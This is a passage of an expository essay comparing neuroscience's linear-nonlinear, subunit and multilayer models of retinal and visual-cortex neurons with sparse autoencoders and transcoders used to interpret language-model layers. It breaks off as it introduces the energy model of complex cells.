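# What neuroscience's record with linear-nonlinear and sparse-coding models suggests for explaining the deep layers of language models

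## The two kinds of model being compared

Sensory neuroscientists have spent some sixty years fitting mathematical models to single neurons. They show an animal a picture or play it a sound, record how strongly a neuron fires, and look for a formula that predicts the firing from the stimulus. Simple formulas, with one weighted sum and one nonlinear curve, work well for many neurons near the start of the sensory pathways but much worse for neurons further in. Researchers who study large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use similar tools. They train a network with a single hidden layer to reproduce part of the language model in terms that a person can read. Language models have dozens of layers, and the neuroscience results raise the question of whether these tools will also work less well on the deep ones.

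The answer depends on what each model takes as input and what it has to predict. The neural models and the language-model tools differ in both, and not all in the same way, so pairing one with another needs some care.

### Fitting models to neurons

The general method is system identification, which means inferring a model of an unknown system from its recorded inputs and outputs. Wu, David and Gallant (2006) treat this as a regression problem in *Complete Functional Characterization of Sensory Neurons by System Identification*. The experimenter records a neuron's responses to stimuli, sets aside roughly a tenth of the data, fits a function to the rest, and tests how well it predicts the held-out responses. Older experiments mostly used synthetic stimuli to test one hypothesis at a time about what a neuron codes, and a model that fitted those stimuli could still fail on natural scenes. Scoring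 models on held-out data allows very different kinds of model to be compared on the same measure.

In a 2006 review, Wu and colleagues judged that the method had worked in simple systems and in the sensory periphery, but less well in the central sensory areas of mammals. There were good first-order models of primary visual cortex and the motion-sensitive area MT, but no comparable model of any other visual area. Researchers had not agreed on a model even for primary auditory cortex. Wu and colleagues attributed the difficulty to central neurons being more nonlinear, representing more abstract attributes of the stimulus, and being more affected by attention, learning and memory. Nonlinearity and abstraction have counterparts in language models, but part of the explanation does not apply to a model with fixed weights, because its responses do not change through learning or fatigue during a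 recording.

Most of the record concerns vision, especially the pathway by which primates recognise objects. Signals travel from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, through a relay in the thalamus called the lateral geniculate nucleus, to primary visual cortex, or V1. From there the pathway, called the ventral stream, runs through areas V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* traces how the stimuli that neurons prefer grow more complex along the stream, from oriented line segments in V1 to whole objects or faces at the front of inferotemporal cortex. A neuron's receptive field, the part and pattern of the stimulus that drives it, also widens. *Enhanced HMAX model with feedforward feature learning for multiclass categorization* gives a factor of about 2.5 from each area to the next, which over the three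 steps from V1 to inferotemporal cortex makes receptive fields about sixteen times larger. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes the resulting representation as selective for an object's identity and tolerant of changes in its position, scale, pose and background.

### The linear-nonlinear model and its score

The basic model in this literature is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

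$$r = f(\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the stimulus written as a list of numbers, and $\mathbf{k}$, the model's receptive field, is a list of weights of the same length. The product $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function $f$ is a fixed curve that turns this sum into $r$, the predicted response, usually a firing rate. The list $\mathbf{x}$ normally covers the recent past as well as the present. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* (Meyer, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a sound split into 64 frequency bands and followed over ten time-steps, which becomes a list of 640 numbers. Experimenters can estimate the weights from responses to random stimuli, using the white-noise method that *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) set out for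 visual neurons.

The stimulus affects the prediction only through a single number, $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. This makes the model easy to fit but also limits it, because two stimuli with the same weighted sum get the same predicted response, however different they look. Suppose a neuron is silent for a blank screen, fires for a bar in either of two places, and is silent when both bars appear together. If $f$ is a rising curve, no choice of weights reproduces this behaviour, because the sum for both bars is larger than for either one.

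A subunit model can reproduce it. Each subunit is a small filter with its own nonlinearity, and the model adds up the subunits' outputs before a final curve:

$$r = f\Big(\sum_n w_n\, g_n(\mathbf{k}_n\cdot\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

The $\mathbf{k}_n$ are the filters, the $g_n$ their nonlinearities and the $w_n$ the weights of the sum. Three subunits are enough to model the neuron with two bars. Two of them respond to one bar each, and the third, which has a negative weight, is active only when both bars are present. Meyer and colleagues point out that this model has the structure of a multilayer perceptron, the standard artificial neural network. Wu and colleagues list a network with one hidden layer among the model classes of their field, and add that physiologists had rarely used such networks because they are hard to interpret. Researchers later used the same kind of network as a tool for interpretation,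 after finding a way to keep most of its hidden units inactive at any moment.

A score for any of these models has to allow for noise. A neuron's response varies even when the same stimulus is repeated, so no model that takes only the stimulus as input can predict everything. Explainable variance is the part of a neuron's response variance that repeats across presentations of the same stimulus, and it is the most that a stimulus-driven model can capture. If a neuron's responses have a total variance of 10, of which 4 is explainable and 6 is noise, a model that captures 2 explains 20% of the total variance and 50% of the explainable variance.

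Experimenters estimate the repeatable part by showing the stimulus several times and averaging the responses. Averaging over $N$ repeats divides the variance of independent noise by $N$ and leaves the repeatable part unchanged. With ten repeats, the averaged response in the example has an expected variance of $4 + 6/10 = 4.6$. Meyer and colleagues' estimator multiplies this by $N$, subtracts the average variance of the single trials and divides by $N-1$, which gives $(46 - 10)/9 = 4$. Many papers instead report the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Its square is the fraction of variance explained, so explaining 20% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45.

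When recordings are short, a model scores too high on the data it was fitted to, because it has partly fitted the noise. On held-out data, fitting the noise lowers the score below what the best version of the model could reach, and for a very noisy neuron the score can fall below zero. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat the two scores as an upper and a lower estimate, and extrapolate both across a population of neurons to zero noise.

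Most of this problem doesn't arise with language models. A network run twice on the same text gives the same internal activity, apart from rounding, so all of its variance is explainable. If a tool captures half the variance of a language model's layer, the comparable figure for the neuron above is therefore 50%. Comparing it with the 20% figure would make the language-model tool look better only because the network is less noisy than the neuron.

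### What researchers fit to language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position a transformer, the usual design for such models, keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of a layer as

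$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}} = \mathbf{x} + \text{attention}(\mathbf{x}, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{next}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately, through one hidden layer of nonlinear units. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

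Early work on interpreting artificial networks examined one neuron at a time, which was difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as each feature is rarely active. If this is right, the interpretable units are directions in the space of activity. There are more of these directions than neurons, and researchers have to train a second network to find them. This second network is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to reproduce part of the original so that researchers can study it instead.

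A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active dictionary features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one filter per feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive value. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the direction that each active feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and the vectors $\mathbf{b}$ are constant offsets. There are usually far more features than dimensions in $\mathbf{x}$, and a penalty during training keeps most features off. The surrogate's L0 is the average number of features active at once.

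A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the two differ only in this training objective. The change is meant to make it easier to trace how features affect each other across an MLP. To trace how an SAE feature before an MLP affects one after it, researchers have to go through all the MLP's neurons, and the strength of the link changes from input to input. The direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is the earlier feature's activation on the current text multiplied by a fixed number. That number is the dot product of the earlier feature's output direction with the later feature's filter, and researchers can compute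 it without running the model on any text. With a similar calculation on the vocabulary of GPT-2, a small model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a first-layer feature whose strongest tokens were endings of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "chenko".

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give its prediction for the MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ as

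$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}, \qquad \mathbf{a}^{\ell'} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell'})$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the activities of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The training trades accuracy, summed over all layers, against sparsity. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains the appeal of the longer reach: a transcoder confined to one layer tends to rediscover the same feature at layer after layer, whereas a CLT can represent it once and let its effects carry forward.

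Researchers can build a replacement model by swapping the MLP in every layer of the original network for transcoders. For the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still quotes this figure. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a corrected version that keeps the original's attention patterns fixed and adds back whatever the transcoders missed, so that its output matches the original's exactly. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way. Faithfulness is the degree to which a surrogate computes its output by the same intermediate steps as the original network. Ameisen and colleagues test it separately by altering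 features and checking whether both models respond alike.

### Which model is a relative of which

Interpretability researchers usually put all of these surrogates in one family. Sharkey and colleagues call it sparse dictionary learning, and Ameisen and colleagues write of "sparse coding models". The grouping is fair as a description of their ancestry. Sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996, describes each input as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary, balancing accuracy against the number of elements used. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from there into the study of language. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues applied it to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Human judges picked the odd word out of a group 71% of the time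 with the sparse vectors, compared with 57% with the originals. Others applied sparse coding to the inner layers of the language model BERT in 2021, and work with SAEs on transformers followed from 2023.

For a question about depth, though, a model's task matters more than its origins. Sparse coding and the SAE both describe a representation. Each must reconstruct the vector it receives, without having to model how that vector was produced. Sparse coding is therefore the right neuroscience counterpart to the SAE.

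A transcoder has to predict an output from an input, which is the task of the LN and subunit models. The resemblance is close enough to check term by term. Write $\mathbf{e}_i$ for the filter of feature $i$, $c_i$ for its offset and $d_{ji}$ for its weight on the $j$-th entry of the MLP's output. The transcoder's prediction for that entry is

$$\hat{y}_j = b_j + \sum_i d_{ji}\,\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

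This is the subunit model with $\mathbf{e}_i$ replacing $\mathbf{k}_n$, $d_{ji}$ replacing $w_n$, a ReLU with an offset as the subunit's nonlinearity, and no final nonlinearity, only an added constant $b_j$. A subunit model usually predicts one neuron's response using a few filters fitted to a few hours of noisy recording. A transcoder predicts every entry of a long vector using one shared pool of thousands of filters or more, fitted to as much noiseless data as its makers' budget allows. It is also trained with a sparsity penalty that seldom takes the same form in neuroscience.

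Ameisen and colleagues' use of the word "feature" suggests the same division. They take the word partly from the "feature detectors" of neuroscience, and find that it suits a transcoder's units better than an SAE's directions because it conveys a role in computation.

Both fields also give a similar warning about models that predict well. Meyer and colleagues insist that even a cascade laid out like the anatomy is an abstract description of a computation, and that nobody should read its parameters as physical properties of the neuron. Sharkey and colleagues object that sparse dictionaries decompose the activity going into and out of a network's mechanisms but don't describe the mechanisms themselves. They direct this objection at all sparse dictionary methods, but it seems to apply more strongly to SAEs, since a transcoder at least proposes a function from the MLP's input to its output, though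 that function can fit the data and still be wrong.

### Span

A surrogate's span is the number of nonlinear stages between its input and what it predicts, and it measures how much computation the surrogate has to stand in for. In the table, each brain area and each MLP counts as one stage.

| Model | Reads | Predicts | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding of images | an image patch | the same patch | 0 |
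| SAE | one layer's activations | the same activations | 0 |
| Per-layer transcoder | an MLP's input | that MLP's output | 1 |
| LN model of a V1 neuron | the image | the neuron's response | about 3 |
| LN model of a V4 neuron | the image | the neuron's response | about 5 |
| CLT | the residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones | from 1 to the number of layers |

The neural counts are rough because the retina alone contains several layers of cells, and signals in the cortex also run backwards and sideways. Attention in language models is nonlinear too, so counting only the MLPs understates how many nonlinear steps a surrogate covers when it reaches across layers.

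Even so, the two kinds of model differ greatly in how many stages they skip. An LN model of a V4 neuron takes the image as input and has to approximate the retina, the thalamus, V1, V2 and V4 itself with one nonlinearity, so it skips about four stages. A per-layer transcoder approximates one hidden layer with one hidden layer, so it skips none. This is as true at layer 40 as at layer 2, because the transcoder's input is whatever arrives at its own layer, not the text. The equivalent in physiology would be to record every cell that feeds a V4 neuron and use those recordings as the model's input instead of the image. Poor scores for LN models in V4 are therefore no direct evidence against transcoders in deep layers. Deep layers may still be harder to fit, but skipped stages would not be the reason.

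CLTs differ in that their features can skip MLPs. In the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues, the first layer has no MLP, so the CLT covers 17 layers. That makes 153 pairs of a layer where features read and a layer where they write. Only 17 of these pairs have a span of one; in the other 136, the features skip at least one MLP. How much of the prediction comes from the longer spans depends on training, so it can't be inferred from the number of pairs alone. But the architecture allows a CLT to account for a late stage directly from an early one, as an LN model of V4 must.

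### Earlier borrowings from neuroscience

Several groups have already brought ideas from neuroscience into interpretability. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues propose that researchers organise their work by the vision scientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. They find that interpretability has concentrated on the physical parts and left the problem level relatively unexplored. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends neuroscience methods that few have tried on artificial networks, including dynamical systems analysis and tools from the mapping of neural wiring. Other neuroscience methods are already in use. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a layer's activity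 carries some piece of information, is essentially the multi-voxel pattern analysis used in brain imaging.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making a historical argument. Neuroscientists who found cells selective for faces at first took such cells to explain how the brain represents objects. Later work examined the information that many cells carry jointly, and then how the activity of a population changes over time. Hu, Jiang and colleagues say that research on artificial vision networks followed the same sequence. Researchers first found units that detect recognisable objects, then discovered that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task. They conclude that identifying an interpretable unit does not yet identify a mechanism.

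That lesson is about what we can conclude from a readable unit, and it would apply equally in the first layer and the last. None of these works uses the neural models' falling scores along the sensory pathway to predict how accurate a surrogate should be at a given depth. The neural scores and the layer-by-layer measurements on language models come from separate literatures, and an argument about depth has to draw on both.

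## Linear-nonlinear models of the retina

An LN model should suit the retina better than any later part of the visual pathway. Few cells stand between the light and the output, and experimenters can lay a piece of isolated retina on a grid of electrodes and project any picture onto it. Photoreceptors, the cells that detect light, pass signals to bipolar cells, which excite ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the brain. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways. Most of the models below predict when a ganglion cell will produce a spike, the brief electrical pulse it sends to the brain.

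### Measuring the filter with white noise

To find a ganglion cell's filter, the experimenter shows it white noise, for example a checkerboard in which every square takes a new random brightness on every frame. Each time the cell fires, the experimenter keeps the last fraction of a second of the movie. The average of these clips is the spike-triggered average:

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,\mathbf{x}_t}{\sum_t f_t}$$

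Here $f_t$ is the number of spikes at time $t$, and $\mathbf{x}_t$ lists the brightness of every square over the preceding frames, relative to the mean grey. A square that doesn't affect the cell is bright before a spike as often as it is dark, so it averages to grey. For one macaque cell, Chichilnisky obtained a bright patch with a faint darker ring 45 milliseconds before the spike, which faded to grey at about 200 milliseconds before it.

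The experimenter next estimates the output curve $f$ by computing $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t$ for every moment of the recording, grouping moments with nearly equal values, and averaging the spike counts in each group. Plotting these averages against $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t$ gives the curve. The scale of the filter is arbitrary, because doubling the filter and stretching the curve horizontally by a factor of two leaves every prediction unchanged.

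The average recovers the right filter because the noise is symmetric. If the brightness values are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, any two stimulus vectors of the same length are equally likely, a property called spherical symmetry. Suppose the neuron follows the LN model with filter $\mathbf{k}$. Every stimulus $\mathbf{x}$ has a mirror image $\mathbf{x}^*$ across the line through $\mathbf{k}$. The two are equally likely and have the same weighted sum, so the neuron responds equally to both. Their components perpendicular to $\mathbf{k}$ are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average, which leaves only the direction of $\mathbf{k}$.

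This holds for almost any shape of $f$. The exception is a neuron that responds equally to a pattern and its negative. The neuron's average is then zero, so physiologists need a related method, spike-triggered covariance.

Without the symmetry, the average can be wrong. Take a neuron that sees two pixels, gives them weights of 2 and 1, and fires only when the weighted sum exceeds 2. If each pixel is either $+1$ or $-1$, only the stimulus $(1, 1)$ makes it fire, so the spike-triggered average is $(1, 1)$ and the two pixels appear equally important. Two-valued noise is still common, and Chichilnisky gives conditions under which it is safe. One is that the response is zero below a weighted sum of zero and rises in a straight line above it. The neuron in the example would then respond with 3 to $(1, 1)$ and 1 to $(1, -1)$, and the average would have the correct ratio of 2 to 1. Another is that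 the cell's inputs add up light over many frames, because a sum of many random values is close to Gaussian.

Photographs depart much further from the symmetry. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a pixel that does not affect the cell will still tend to be bright before a spike if its neighbour drives the cell. A linear transformation can correct for this in some cases, but it needs a lot of data and does not work for every distribution. Several experiments described below therefore measured the filter with white noise and used it to predict responses to natural images.

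### Results under white noise

Chichilnisky tested the LN model on a macaque ganglion cell using a uniform field that flickered at random. After fitting the model, he repeated a new 20-second sequence 25 times. The model predicted the spikes of the tenth repeat with a root-mean-square error of 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond bin, and the average of the nine earlier repeats predicted them with an error of 0.382. For a second cell, the model did about as well as the average of ten repeats, but averaging more repeats gave an error of 0.465, compared with the model's 0.499. Across 25 cells from three macaque retinas and 12 from a salamander retina, the model generally came close to the accuracy of repeated trials.

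These close matches are partly due to the measure. An average of nine trials has a ninth of the noise variance of a single trial, so noise in the tenth trial accounts for about nine-tenths of the squared error in the first comparison. This makes differences between models look small. The uniform field also had no spatial pattern, so it could not test whether the cell sums light linearly across its receptive field.

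A later model added two influences besides the stimulus. A ganglion cell that has just fired is briefly unable to fire again, and neighbouring cells often fire together. Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008), in *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*, included both in a generalized linear model (GLM). The firing rate of cell $i$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \exp\Big(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{l}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{s}_j + b_i\Big)$$

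where $\mathbf{s}_j$ lists the recent spikes of cell $j$. The filter $\mathbf{h}_i$ gives the effect of the cell's own spikes, the coupling filters $\mathbf{l}_{ij}$ give the effects of the other cells' spikes, and $b_i$ is a constant. Because of the exponential, each term multiplies the rate. In one example, a spike in a neighbouring cell of the same type briefly tripled it.

Pillow and colleagues recorded all 27 parasol cells, a common type of ganglion cell, in a small patch of macaque retina. Eleven were ON cells, which fire when the light increases, and 16 were OFF cells, which fire when it decreases. The stimulus was two-valued white noise at 120 frames a second. They fitted the model to seven minutes of spikes, with a penalty that removed unnecessary couplings, and then showed a new ten-second sequence 200 times. For 26 of the 27 cells, the model captured 80–95% of the variance in the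 average response. Averaging over 200 repeats leaves little noise, so these figures are close to fractions of the explainable variance.

A version of the GLM without coupling predicted the average responses equally well. Coupling improved predictions of single trials, adding about 8% more information per spike, and let Pillow and colleagues recover 20% more information about the stimulus from the spikes. Nearby cells share noise, so the activity of one helps predict the random part of another's response. Like the LN model, the GLM has only one linear filter per cell for the part that depends on the stimulus. The couplings may not correspond to physical connections, because Pillow and colleagues note that shared input noise could also produce them.

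### The gap on natural scenes

*Testing pseudo-linear models of responses to natural scenes in primate retina* (Heitman, Brackbill et al., 2016) evaluates models of this family on natural scenes. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (McIntosh, Maheswaranathan et al., 2017) cites that work as evidence that LN models fail to generalise to natural stimuli. It likewise reports that neither LN models nor GLMs captured the salamander retina's responses to natural images.

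In the salamander, LN models had difficulty with natural scenes and also captured only a small fraction of the response to white noise with fine squares. McIntosh and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had often used coarse squares or no spatial pattern at all. If one square covers most of a receptive field, every part of the field receives the same light, and a cell that combines light nonlinearly across space will look much like one that adds it linearly.

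The size of the problem varies from cell to cell. In *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021) flashed up to 300 photographs onto pieces of mouse retina, showing each one ten times for 200 milliseconds, and counted the spikes. They analysed 900 cells with reliable responses. They estimated each cell's filter from its responses to white noise, but fitted the output curve to its responses to photographs and tested it on held-out photographs. They also let the curve rise on both sides, to fit cells that respond to both brightening and dimming. Because the curve was so flexible, poor predictions were probably due to the filter.

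The LN model's noise-corrected correlation was near 1 for many cells, but far lower for a broad tail of others. To find out why, Karamanlis and Gollisch paired photographs that had nearly the same weighted sum for a given cell, so that the LN model predicted nearly the same response to both. They compared the photographs' spatial contrast, meaning how much the brightness varied within the centre of the receptive field. In 72% of the cells, the photograph with more contrast tended to produce more spikes. In 22%, contrast had no detectable effect, and the LN model's median correlation for these cells was 0.91, which corresponds to about 83% of the explainable variance. In another 5%, contrast reduced the response.

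This variation may help explain why earlier studies disagreed, since they may have recorded different types of cell. Karamanlis and Gollisch cite studies in mouse and primate in which linear receptive fields were good enough for natural stimuli, and others in which they were not.

Artificial stimuli could also make a cell look less linear than it was on photographs. Physiologists have long tested for nonlinear summation with a grating of black and white bars that repeatedly swap places. A cell that adds light linearly will not respond if the bars are balanced across its receptive field, because the total light stays the same. In the mouse recordings, the finest grating a cell could detect had almost no relation to its LN score on photographs (a rank correlation of 0.11). The LN model fitted some cells well on photographs even though they responded clearly to fine bars, because differences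 in average brightness are relatively large in photographs and can dominate the spike count. The strength of the nonlinear part of the grating response relative to the linear part predicted the LN score better, but still weakly (a correlation of −0.34).

### Subunits and where they come from

A ganglion cell's sensitivity to spatial contrast can arise from the bipolar cells that feed it. Suppose two bipolar cells feed one ganglion cell, and light of contrast $+1$ falls on the first and $-1$ on the second. An LN model with equal weights adds these to zero and predicts no response. In the subunit model, each bipolar cell is a subunit that passes on increases and blocks decreases, so the ganglion cell receives $1 + 0$ and fires.

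Recovering a ganglion cell's subunits from its spikes is harder than recovering a single filter. Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017), in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, recovered subunits by collecting the white-noise patterns that preceded a cell's spikes and approximating each one as a weighted sum of 20 shared patterns. Bright and dark pixels within one subunit cancel, so the stimuli that make a cell fire tend to have similar values across each subunit, and the shared patterns capture this regularity. Like sparse coding, the method learns a common set of elements, but it makes them compact by forbidding negative pixel values in them. Some of the 20 patterns were compact patches within the receptive field, and the rest looked like noise.

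To test whether the patches were real bipolar cells, Liu and colleagues recorded from 17 bipolar cells in salamander retina with fine electrodes while also recording the ganglion cells' spikes. Nine had receptive fields that closely matched a patch, with an overlap above 0.5 and as high as 0.86, more than chance would produce. The others may not have been connected to the recorded ganglion cells. Few models in this field have had their internal parts checked so directly against parts of the circuit.

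A subunit model built from the patches also predicted responses to held-out white noise better than the LN model did, and was better at ranking 300 photographs by the number of spikes they evoked. Scrambling the pixels between patches removed much of the improvement, so the layout of the subunits mattered as well as the extra nonlinearity.

Similar results hold for moving natural images in mammals. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, subunit models improved on LN models for most types of ganglion cell in marmosets and mice, but not for two types of mouse OFF cell. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* uses a simpler model that takes the variation in brightness within the receptive field as a second input. This model also outperforms linear summation in marmosets, by an amount that depends on the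 cell type.

The subunits themselves are not always linear. Researchers usually assumed that a bipolar cell sums light linearly and that the nonlinearity arises where the cell releases its transmitter. Schreyer and Gollisch (2021) tested this in *Nonlinear spatial integration in retinal bipolar cells shapes the encoding* by measuring voltages inside salamander bipolar cells and fitting LN models to those voltages.

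| Stimulus | Sample | Variance explained by the LN model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform field flickering at random | 11 cells | 68–97% |
| White noise with spatial pattern | 29 cells | 13–83% |
| Natural movies | 9 cells, 19 recordings | 45–91% |

Under patterned noise, the cells that summed light less linearly had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.7. There was no such relation under the uniform field. Nine cells saw both kinds of noise, and their scores on the two were not significantly correlated. Nine is a small sample, but some of these cells clearly scored high under the uniform field and low under the pattern. The natural movies were, if anything, a little easier for the model than patterned noise. Natural stimuli are therefore not always the harder test, because the difficulty depends on how much a stimulus varies within the receptive field.

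In primates, some of the nonlinearity begins even earlier. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, recorded from macaque cones, the photoreceptors used in daylight, and from the horizontal and bipolar cells they feed. When light flickered randomly around a fixed average level, the cones responded almost linearly, but the horizontal and bipolar cells did not. This places one nonlinearity at the cone's output synapse. Stronger changes in light revealed a second nonlinearity inside the cone, which adapts to the light falling on it and so becomes more sensitive in dark parts of an image than in bright ones.

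One photograph showed a bright branch against a darker background. The photograph was brighter on average than the grey blank screen, so a horizontal cell that summed light linearly should have responded as it does to a brighter spot. The actual cell responded in the opposite direction. A model in which each cone adapts separately accounts for this, because adaptation increases the influence of the many dark pixels and reduces that of the few bright ones. The model's predictions correlated with the measured responses to photographs at above 0.9. The nonlinear responses to gratings in horizontal and bipolar cells were about half as strong as those in ganglion cells, so later stages probably add to the effect. Raval and colleagues caution that the early and late contributions are hard to separate because they have similar properties.

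### Networks with several layers

If a ganglion cell's response depends on several nonlinear stages, a model with several stages should predict it better than a model with one. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) count three places with strong rectification, which passes signals of one sign and blocks those of the other: the outputs of bipolar cells, the outputs of amacrine cells, and the spiking of ganglion cells. By this count, an LN model of a ganglion cell spans three nonlinear stages, although the whole retina is a single stage when counting by brain area.

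McIntosh and colleagues had already tried convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They trained the networks to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to fine white noise and to photographs moved to mimic small eye movements. Accuracy on held-out data increased with depth up to three layers, then levelled off. For both kinds of stimulus, the three-layer networks were far more accurate than LN models and GLMs, and came close to the limit set by the cells' variability.

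The network overfitted less than the LN model, even though it had about 150,000 parameters and the simpler models had about 4,000. More parameters usually make overfitting worse when data are limited, so the parameter count does not readily explain the network's advantage. A network trained on 25 minutes of recording predicted new responses better than an LN model fitted to the full 60 minutes. Networks trained on white noise also transferred better to natural scenes. GLMs transferred particularly badly, which McIntosh and colleagues attribute to the exponential, because changes in average brightness in natural scenes pushed the predicted firing rates to extreme values.

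A network could predict the retina's output well but compute it differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked this with recordings from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other salamander retinas, which they had not used in training. They showed the cells and the network the same white noise, then searched the network's two hidden layers, each with eight types of unit, for the unit that best matched each cell. These matches were about as close as the best matches between one recorded cell and another. Networks trained from different random starting points developed similar units.

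This is good evidence that the network's intermediate signals resemble the retina's, but it has limits. Choosing the best match for each cell favours high correlations, although the comparison between real cells had the same advantage. Most of the recordings were from OFF cells, so they did not represent the full range of cell types. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not think each layer corresponds to one class of cell, so a first-layer unit need not behave like a bipolar cell. A good match for single units also does not show which computations each stage of the circuit performs.

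The choice of training stimulus mattered even for these networks. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells respond when the next flash was due. Networks trained on natural scenes reproduced this response, although their training data contained no such flashes. Networks of the same design trained on white noise did not, even though they predicted responses to new white noise well. They also largely failed to reproduce ganglion cells' faster responses to stronger flashes. Even in the retina, a high score on held-out data did not guarantee that a model would work on another kind of stimulus, because held-out data usually come from the same kind as the training data. The same caution applies to a language-model surrogate tested only on text like its training text.

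## Linear-nonlinear models of primary visual cortex

A typical ganglion cell responds to a spot of light or dark with a contrasting ring around it. Many neurons in V1, two stages later, respond to an edge or a bar at a particular angle. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from V1 in cats around 1960, divided these neurons into simple and complex cells, partly by whether a map of a cell's receptive field predicts its responses to other stimuli. The map roughly predicts the responses of simple cells, so the LN model suits them, but a model of a complex cell needs at least two filters.

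### Simple cells and the energy model

A simple cell's receptive field has ON regions, where light excites the cell, next to OFF regions, where darkness excites it. The regions are long and narrow, so the filter $\mathbf{k}$ looks like a few parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. Sparse coding of photographs produces similar filters without using any neural recordings.

Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005), review how well such filters predict cells' responses. A simple cell's filter precisely predicts the angle, stripe width and drift rate of the grating the cell prefers. The filter alone overestimates the responses to other gratings, and the output curve corrects much of this error. Suppose the weighted sum is 10 for the preferred grating and 5 for one tilted 20 degrees away from it. If the cell fires in proportion to how far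 the sum exceeds a threshold of 4, its responses are 6 and 1, so the tilted grating evokes a sixth of the best response instead of half.

In a harder test, described in the review, experimenters flashed 500 photographs to ferrets while recording from simple cells. For the best-predicted cell, the predictions of a purely linear filter, fitted by eye, had a correlation of 0.73 with the responses, explaining about 53% of the variance. Predictions for the other cells were worse, but the errors were mostly in the size of the responses, and the photographs that excited a cell most were usually of the kind its filter predicted.

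A complex cell also prefers a particular angle and stripe width, but it responds to light and dark bars alike, at any position within its receptive field. The usual description is the energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen proposed in 1985:

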